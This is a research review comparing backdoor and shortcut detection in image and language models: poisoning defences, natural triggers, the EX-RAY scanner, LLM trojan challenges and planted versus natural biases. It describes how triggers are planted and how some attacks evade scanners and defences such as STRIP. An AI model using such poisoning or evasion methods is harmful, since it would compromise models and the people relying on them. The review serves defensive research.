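Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as a yes-or-no property of an input, with φ(x) = 1 if the input x has the property and φ(x) = 0 if it doesn't. "Contains cat ears" and "contains a red square" are both features. The support of a feature is the set of training examples that have it, so the support of a trigger includes all the poisoned examples.

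The strength of a feature is the effect of adding one more example of it to the training data. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with the feature, for models whose training data contained exactly k other examples with it. Then:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The output here is the margin, the logit for the example's label minus the highest logit for any other label. If the average margin is 2.00 after training on 250 examples with the feature and 2.03 after training on 251, then s(250) is 0.03. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more photograph of it should help a model recognise the breed quite a lot, while one more picture with grass in it has much less effect.

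To measure the strength of a trigger, the researchers added a small red square to a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and gave those pictures the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. Each half contained about 250 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average, but the exact number varied by chance.

For each picture, they averaged the margins of the networks that had trained on exactly k poisoned pictures but not on that picture. When k is 250, only about 1,800 of the 100,000 networks would qualify for a given picture, which helps explain why they trained so many. Each network took about 40 seconds to train.

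Adding more poisoned examples (a larger k) raised the margins of the poisoned pictures but had little effect on those of the clean pictures. The red square therefore had a positive strength.

### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues replace the usual assumptions with one of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. More precisely, suppose that p training examples contain the trigger and each network trains on a share α of the data. For every other feature with p examples, they assume:

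s(αp) for the trigger ≥ s(αp) for the other feature + δ

Here δ is positive. They argue that if the assumption is false, some other feature would make a more effective trigger, and a defender has no reason to look for the planted one first. This changes the goal from finding what an attacker planted to finding what an attacker could best exploit.

The defender doesn't know which examples contain the trigger, so the method first estimates how much each training example affects the margin on every other example. These estimates, called datamodels, add up the separate effects. If training on one picture raises a margin by 0.2 and training on another raises it by 0.1, the estimated effect of both is 0.3. For the examples that have a given feature, the strength is then roughly:

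strength ≈ average effect of training examples with the feature − average effect of those without it

A strong feature therefore corresponds to a group of pictures that raise one another's margins. There are too many possible groups to check, so the algorithm starts with a random group and swaps pictures in and out as long as this improves the result. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. Pictures that often end up in the final groups get high scores. Khaddaj and colleagues usually removed the highest-scoring 10% and trained a new network on the rest.

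They tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In attacks 5 and 6, the attacker kept the correct labels but slightly distorted the pictures to make the trigger easier to learn. In attacks 7 and 8, the only change was the trigger. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence.

| Attack | Share poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
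|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, changed labels | 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2, changed labels | 5% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3, changed labels | 1.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 4, changed labels | 5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 5, correct labels, distorted | 1.5% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 6, correct labels, distorted | 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
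| 7, correct labels | 5% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 8, correct labels | 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better than the new method against the first six attacks. It also lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the new method. It did clearly worse against attacks 7 and 8, probably because the network can still learn what a class looks like from those poisoned pictures, which helps it classify clean ones.

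The poor results for spectral signatures are surprising, because Tran and colleagues had used the method to remove nearly all the poison from the same dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of it, so the table may understate how well the method can work.

Khaddaj and colleagues' assumption failed for attack 2. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 for the other attacks. Each random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, which was enough for the networks to learn the trigger. One more example therefore made no difference, and the trigger's strength was close to zero. When they trained the networks on 30% of the data instead of half, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

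The margin starts low and ends high as the number of poisoned examples grows, so a successful trigger has to be strong at some number of them. The method works only if the trigger is strong at the number that the random subsets contain. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned. A defender, who wouldn't know this, would have to try several subset sizes and train another 100,000 networks for each.

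Like spectral signatures, the method always removes the highest-scoring pictures, so it cannot identify a clean dataset. When 1.5% of the pictures are poisoned and the method removes 10%, at least 85% of the removed pictures are clean.

### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

Tennis balls and antlers could be isolated cases. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* tests whether such weaknesses are common in 56 models downloaded from the internet, including 40 that classify images, 14 that classify text and two that analyse computer programs. It defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a normally trained model that someone can exploit with a fixed change to the input. The change makes the model give a chosen label, although a person would still see the original class.

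The researchers started with 20 known ways to plant a backdoor and looked for natural counterparts. Like other scanners, their program searches for a small change that forces the model to give a particular label. For images, it can limit the number of changed pixels, the total change across all pixels, the largest change to any pixel or the change in style. A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the corresponding planted one.

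The researchers found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65, all of them patches. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels produced the target label on 94% of the validation pictures. The researchers compared it with a planted patch of about 48 × 48 pixels. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's answer for 90% of the test reviews.

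The table shows the average success rate of several kinds of natural trigger on 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Change to the picture | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Part of another picture covers half of it | 99.95% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 95.5% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Faint overlay of a pattern | 86.4% |
| Another picture, as if reflected in glass | 79.7% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
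| Slight warping | 31.5% |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried five or six target labels per model and reported the highest success rate. They also counted test pictures that already belonged to the target class, about a tenth of the total. The first row is weak evidence of a backdoor, because covering half of a picture with another one can change the right answer. A small patch that works on most pictures is stronger evidence.

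The triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Four triggers constructed using three CIFAR-10 models were tested on five others with different designs, and most still worked more than 70% of the time. Models trained on the same pictures apparently learn some of the same shortcuts.

Natural triggers also got past defences against planted ones. STRIP, for example, blends an input with other pictures and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes. For natural patches that worked on every class, STRIP caught at least 80% of triggered inputs in only three of 20 models. The researchers think a planted patch usually introduces something foreign to the data, whereas a natural one uses features the model already relies on. Many planted triggers therefore differ from natural ones in practice, although an attacker can choose one that doesn't.

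*Natural Backdoor Datasets* uses "natural" differently, to describe an everyday trigger object that was already in the photographs. Someone still plants these backdoors by changing the labels.

### Sorting a scanner's alarms

Natural triggers cause many of scanners' false alarms. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from TrojAI with two classes of artificial traffic signs, both blue octagons with different symbols in the middle. A scanner called ABS found a small patch that made a clean model confuse the two classes, and reported a backdoor. The patch looked like the symbol on the target sign, so ABS had only found the ordinary difference between the classes.

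EX-RAY checks the triggers that another scanner finds. It assumes that a natural trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the original class from the target class, while a planted one consists mostly of other features. It works in three steps:

1. It looks for the smallest set of internal feature maps that distinguishes the two classes. Swapping these maps between a picture of one class and a picture of the other must also swap the model's answers.
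2. It does the same for pictures of the original class with and without the trigger.
3. It compares the two sets. If they overlap enough, it treats the trigger as natural.

Each feature map gets a value from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed), and the overlap can be written as:

overlap = sum of the lower value for each map / lower of the two sets' totals

Suppose there are four maps whose values for distinguishing the classes are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the trigger's values are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the overlap is 1.8/2, or 0.9, so the trigger is probably natural. If they are 0, 0.2, 1 and 0.8, the overlap is 0.2/2, or 0.1, which suggests that somebody planted it. Even when the overlap is low, a further check can classify the trigger as natural if each set of maps can replace the other.

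The table shows results for ABS alone and then with EX-RAY on TrojAI's public models.

| Round and trigger | Poisoned models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254, then 198 of 276 | 218, then 19 of 552 |
| 2, filter | 260, then 204 of 276 | 293, then 32 of 552 |
| 3, polygon | 235, then 200 of 252 | 208, then 46 of 504 |
| 3, filter | 213, then 149 of 252 | 334, then 39 of 504 |
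| 4, polygon | 137, then 105 of 143 | 355, then 53 of 504 |
| 4, filter | 331, then 242 of 361 | 376, then 46 of 504 |

Liu and colleagues deliberately let ABS search for large triggers, which produces many false alarms and gives EX-RAY more to remove. The planted polygons in the second round covered up to 3,200 pixels, and with the size limit set that high, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. After tuning, ABS and EX-RAY together also did well on withheld models, with an AUROC of about 0.90 in all three rounds, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for ABS alone.

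The reduction in false alarms matters most when backdoors are rare. If 1% of models were poisoned and the rates for polygons in the second round still applied, about 2% of the alarms from ABS alone would be correct, compared with about 17% with EX-RAY.

Ordinary attribution methods did nearly as well. Liu and colleagues also used integrated gradients to choose the most important neurons, then measured how similar their activity was on triggered pictures and pictures of the target class. For the same polygons, this left 172 correct detections and 29 false alarms, compared with 198 and 19 for EX-RAY.

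One of EX-RAY's mistakes illustrates the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues. The planted trigger was a red polygon, and one of the main differences between the original and target signs was a red or white border. The polygon was so similar to this difference that EX-RAY classified it as natural. EX-RAY would presumably make the same mistake with the hat, because the network had learned to associate hats with cats.

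An attacker can also try to create this kind of overlap deliberately. Liu and colleagues trained a model so that its internal activity on triggered pictures resembled its activity on real pictures of the target class. EX-RAY still detected this model, but at the attack's strongest usable setting it also flagged 65% of clean models. That setting lowered the poisoned model's accuracy on clean pictures to 82%, compared with 89% at the weakest setting.

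### Working phrases that nobody planted

Language models can also respond to phrases that nobody chose as triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example from the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition to reconstruct planted triggers. The best search found phrases that made poisoned models produce the malicious text almost every time (a score of 0.987 out of 1), but these phrases were hardly closer to the planted triggers than random guesses were.

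These phrases aren't necessarily natural backdoors, because poisoning the models may have created them. But an auditor who found one would have the same problem as the user of an image scanner. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) calls such phrases unintended triggers and describes separating them from intended ones as a critical part of the task.

It also reports that a planted phrase may be recognisable as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the phrase make it less effective. Planted phrases were local optima more often in models from the final phase of the challenge than in earlier models, apparently because the organisers had inserted the earlier triggers less tightly. This clue therefore depends on how the attacker trained the model.

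### When the origin matters

EX-RAY treats natural triggers as false alarms that a good scanner should suppress. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, which all six EX-RAY researchers also worked on, argues that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both.

Both views are reasonable because they answer different questions. A buyer checking whether a supplier is dishonest needs to know who created the trigger, while an engineer checking whether strangers can manipulate the model only needs to know that the trigger works. Reese and colleagues note that a model that associates cows with grass may be exploitable, which makes a flawed model harder to distinguish from an attacked one.

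A trigger's origin may also affect how easy the model is to repair. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found, then searched for new ones. A larger trigger is harder to use unnoticed, so an increase in size means the repair has helped. The average size rose from 19 to 97 pixels in the poisoned models but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy (2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0). Removing a natural trigger probably also removes some of what the model uses for its ordinary task.

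Natural triggers also make explanation tools harder to score. If a tester plants a smiley emoji and the tool reports a tennis ball, the tester can add the ball to pictures and run them through both the poisoned model and a matched clean one. If the ball changes the output of both, the tool has found a natural trigger, and the tester should not count the report as a false positive.

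## Do results on planted cues carry over to biases nobody planted?

Nobody has shown that the tools that do best on planted cues also do best on natural biases, and no published study seems to rank several explanation tools on both. Heat maps have revealed some natural biases, which researchers then confirmed by adding or removing the suspected cue. But planted cues are usually easier to find, and recent experiments with language models suggest that some tools score well partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviour.

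### The source tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that sorts pictures by statistics about small local patterns. The two models recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

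The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the pixels:

sum of all pixel scores = model's output

If the output for "horse" is 10 and the scores of the pixels in one corner add up to 6, that corner accounts for 60% of the output. The neural network's heat maps marked the horse and its rider. The older model's heat maps mostly marked the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when setting up the benchmark. Accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. As Delzer and Bender point out, test pictures often contain the same spurious correlations as the training pictures.

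The heat maps only suggested that the older model relied on the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited some pictures to check. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model output "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

The edited car picture works like a photograph stamped with a yellow square. In effect, the researchers turned a natural bias into a planted test after the model was trained. But they could do this only because a heat map had already led them to the tag.

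The neural network also had a shortcut. It accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes. They found it only with SpRAy, the method that groups similar heat maps, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output.

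### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found several natural biases in the same models. Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained models on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and of other people from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

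DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the edges of the picture, the patient's shoulders or the letters that label left and right.

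The researchers tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. They measured the effect in log odds, where the odds are the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of no COVID-19. The swap raised the log odds for the negative X-ray by 13.85, enough to move a prediction from 1% to 99.99%. It lowered the log odds for the positive X-ray by 5.63.

Any edit might change a model's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the output for the negative X-ray more than swapping the letters did, and none caused a larger drop for the positive X-ray. They used the same control for the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive X-rays. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the picture raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all the random swaps did.

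These edits show that the letters and shoulders can change the output, but they involve only a few X-rays and don't measure how much of the models' accuracy depends on each cue. Testing at another hospital helps, but it can miss shortcuts that exist at both hospitals. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patients' positions was also present in the Spanish data, so a model could do fairly well there while still relying on the shoulders.

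### Editing a suspected cue out of text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of check for text classifiers. One of its datasets is MNLI, in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. A model could use this correlation, but the figure doesn't show that it does.

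A language model first proposes patterns and writes each as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether a text contains "never". The program keeps patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the training data. It then checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. For the remaining patterns, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and the program calculates:

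effect = probability of the label after the edit − probability before the edit

If removing the word "never" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.80 to 0.55, the effect is −0.25. A pattern counts as a shortcut only if the average fall is large enough and statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on MNLI and confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them, but that RoBERTa, a related model, relied on only six. Unlike BERT, RoBERTa didn't rely on some of the patterns linked to contradictions. They confirmed no patterns for classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, although the patterns they tested did correlate with the labels. A tool that marked these patterns as important would have detected that correlation in the data rather than something the classifiers relied on.

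The rewrites are less precise than cutting a tag out of a photograph. If a text contains several of the patterns, the program normally removes them together, so it is harder to tell which one caused the change.

### How planted cues and natural biases differ

If a planted cue and a natural one were identical in the training data, the trained models could be identical too, as Khaddaj and colleagues argued using the example of cats in hats. A tool would then do equally well on both. Whether results carry over therefore depends on whether planted cues typically have the same properties as natural ones.

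| Property | Planted cues | Natural biases | Compared with the real task, the planted test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Usually change the output nearly every time | May only make one output more likely | Easier |
| Frequency | From one picture in 3,000 to every picture in a class | Varies; about 20% of the horse photographs had a tag | Harder if the cue is very rare, easier if a whole class has it |
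| Location | Often a patch with a clear outline | Can be a border, a posture or the contrast of the whole picture | Easier |
| Number at once | Usually one or a few | Often several, some of them unknown | Easier |
| Overlap with legitimate evidence | Often none, as with a star on a wallet | Often a lot, as with water around a boat | Easier |
| Name | Usually a familiar object or a short phrase | Sometimes none, as with the padding | Easier |
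| Confirmation | The tester knows the cue and can check it directly | Someone has to suspect the cue before they can edit it | Easier to score |

Some planted cues are exceptions. A planted texture, for example, has no location, and when Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to X-rays of children's hands, both the tag and the bones indicated the child's age.

The difference in strength is hard to avoid because testers discard models that didn't learn the planted cue. In Plumb and colleagues' experiments with COCO photographs, the model learned all the planted blind spots in only 65 of 90 configurations. It was less likely to learn narrow blind spots, such as elephants with people, than broad ones, such as zebras. The remaining configurations therefore contained a larger share of broad blind spots, which are easier to find.

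The forks and apples that Casper and colleagues planted avoid this selection, but their low success rates make a tool's failure hard to interpret.

Cues without a familiar name can be hard to identify even when researchers planted them. Bolaños and colleagues put five spurious correlations into sets of sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of those four, but it described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. The researchers could tell that this was nearly right because they had planted the cue. With a natural bias, someone would have had to test wind, engine noise and other continuous sounds to find out which one mattered.

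### Have the rankings of tools held?

Among the four slice discovery tools that Plumb and colleagues compared, only Domino and Spotlight swapped places between the drawings and COCO. The agreement between two rankings of n tools can be measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite order:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

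Two tools moved by one place each, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15), or 0.8. With only four tools, random rankings agree at least this well one time in six, so the score is weak evidence of real agreement.

The comparison also doesn't include natural biases. Plumb and colleagues planted the failures in the photographs too, and they say it is an open question whether failures planted by mislabelling differ from natural ones. The models probably also had natural blind spots, so the researchers couldn't calculate a false discovery rate on COCO.

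Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested the same tool on planted and natural cues. They wanted to know whether collections of COVID-19 X-rays contained shortcuts in contrast or sharpness, which vary with a hospital's equipment. They split 46,894 normal X-rays into two random halves, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a classifier, which they call a detective, to tell the halves apart.

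Each detective had to pass two tests on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system. On the original X-rays, it should be unable to separate patients with COVID-19 from those without, and its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers planted the shortcut in one group's X-rays, the detective separated the two groups perfectly.

They then ran the detectors on other collections. On COVIDx, a widely available dataset, their AUROC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three other collections, it was between 0.45 and 0.56, about the same as on the clean data. A model trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own test images but 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A model trained on the Henry Ford X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on its own images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others.

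This shows that success on a planted cue can carry over to the same kind of cue in real data. It is weaker evidence that the COVIDx model relied on contrast or sharpness. Zhang and colleagues left standardising these properties for later work, so the drop in performance may have come from other differences, such as the letters in DeGrave and colleagues' X-rays. Someone also had to suspect contrast and sharpness before training the detectives. The study also provides no ranking of detectives to compare, because all five types of network used as detectives did about equally well in the exams.

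### Is failing an easy test a warning?

Some researchers defend planted tests because they are easy. In their report on the SaTML competition, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that not all real faults resemble trojans, but they argue that trojans provide a "basic sanity check". If a tool can't find a smiley emoji that changes the output 96% of the time, it seems unlikely to find a weaker cue that has no name.

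In their 2023 study, however, Casper and colleagues were more cautious, concluding that it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. They expected trojans to be much easier to find than real faults because models learn such a strong link between the trigger and the output. But they had used only 12 triggers and multiple-choice questions, and their triggers didn't cover every kind of feature that can cause a fault.

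This caution makes sense because a planted test can be easier than finding an unplanted bias in most ways, but harder in the one way that matters to a particular tool. SpRAy found the tag that appeared on a fifth of the horse photographs. If the tag had been on one photograph in 3,000, SpRAy would have had very few similar heat maps to group and would probably have failed, even though it is useful for finding more common cues.

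A failure is therefore a serious warning if the planted cue is at least as strong, common and visible as the biases the tool is supposed to find. The comparison between heat maps and an edge detector meets this condition fairly well, because every picture contained a large patch that strongly affected the output. It is hard to argue that most of the heat maps failed because the cue was unrealistic.

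### Tools that detect traces of the planting

High scores are less reassuring, because a tool may detect side effects of the planting that a natural bias would not have. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 language models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow subjects. It compares each model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts:

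trace = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before fine-tuning

The researchers added a multiple of this trace to the model's activity while it generated text. One model had been fine-tuned to express a love of cats. With the trace added, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included "a cozy cat coffee". An automated investigator with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

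Fine-tuning probably leaves this trace because all the examples share a subject, so the model can improve on all of them by learning one constant shift in its activity. When the researchers removed the shift, the model got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. A bias from a small part of a large, varied training set would probably leave a much weaker trace of this kind.

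Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether more realistic planting makes behaviours harder to find. They trained 61 small language models to show one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. In the most realistic method, they changed part of the data from one of a model's original training stages, so the model learned the behaviour along with everything else. The other methods added the behaviour after that training.

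A behaviour that appears more often may be easier to find, regardless of how the researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues had found large differences between training methods in AuditBench, but they did not match the models for how often the behaviour appeared. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a behaviour appeared at rates within six percentage points of the most realistic version's rate.

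Success with activation oracles, activation steering, the logit lens and a modified logit lens varied greatly between training methods, and the most realistic method often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Models that had learned a behaviour by imitating another model's answers were generally even harder to interpret.

Apart from these patterns, the order of the training methods from easiest to hardest changed with the tool, the behaviour and the underlying model, so the choice of training method could also change which tool looks better. Suppose one tool finds 60% of behaviours planted by the first method and 30% of those planted by the second, while another finds 40% and 50%. The first tool would score higher on a benchmark that used only the first method, but lower on one that used only the second.

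These experiments give good reason to distrust rankings based on a single way of planting cues. They don't show which ranking would hold for natural biases. Even in the most realistic models, researchers chose the behaviour and put it into the data, and the models had only about a billion parameters.

### A test that could settle the question

The most direct test would pair each model that has a confirmed natural bias with a second model that has a matching planted cue. For the horse photographs, researchers could remove the source tags, add a different tag to a fifth of the cow photographs, and train a new classifier. They would need to check that each tag changes the output about equally often, and to include models without either tag to count false alarms.

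People who didn't know about the tags would then use each tool on all the models and write down what they suspected. The researchers would test each suspicion by editing new pictures, with random edits as a control. If the tools ranked the same on both kinds of model, tests on planted cues would be a reasonable substitute for tests on natural ones, at least when the cues are matched. If the rankings differed, tests that use the usual triggers, which are stronger and simpler, would be even harder to justify.

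Researchers should also vary the strength of the planted cue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier studies of text classifiers for covering only extreme cases. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies the share of dog pictures in the training data that carry a coloured patch, from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. The researchers then added the patch to pictures of ships to measure how much each model relied on it. If a tool revealed the patch only when nearly every dog picture had one, its success on strong triggers would be little evidence that it could find weaker natural biases.

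The choice of natural biases could distort the comparison. Researchers know about the horse tag because they found it with a heat map, so a test that includes it favours heat maps. Finding biases by other means, such as comparing accuracy across the hospitals and scanners recorded in the data, would be fairer. The test would also need many biases. If a tool finds 12 of 20, its success rate is 60% with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish it from a tool that finds half.

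Plumb and colleagues propose an easier test that doesn't require known biases. People look at a tool's results and name a group of pictures they think the model does badly on, such as zebras outdoors. The researchers then collect new pictures of that group and measure the model's accuracy on them. This would show how often a tool leads people to a correct suspicion, but not how many biases it misses.
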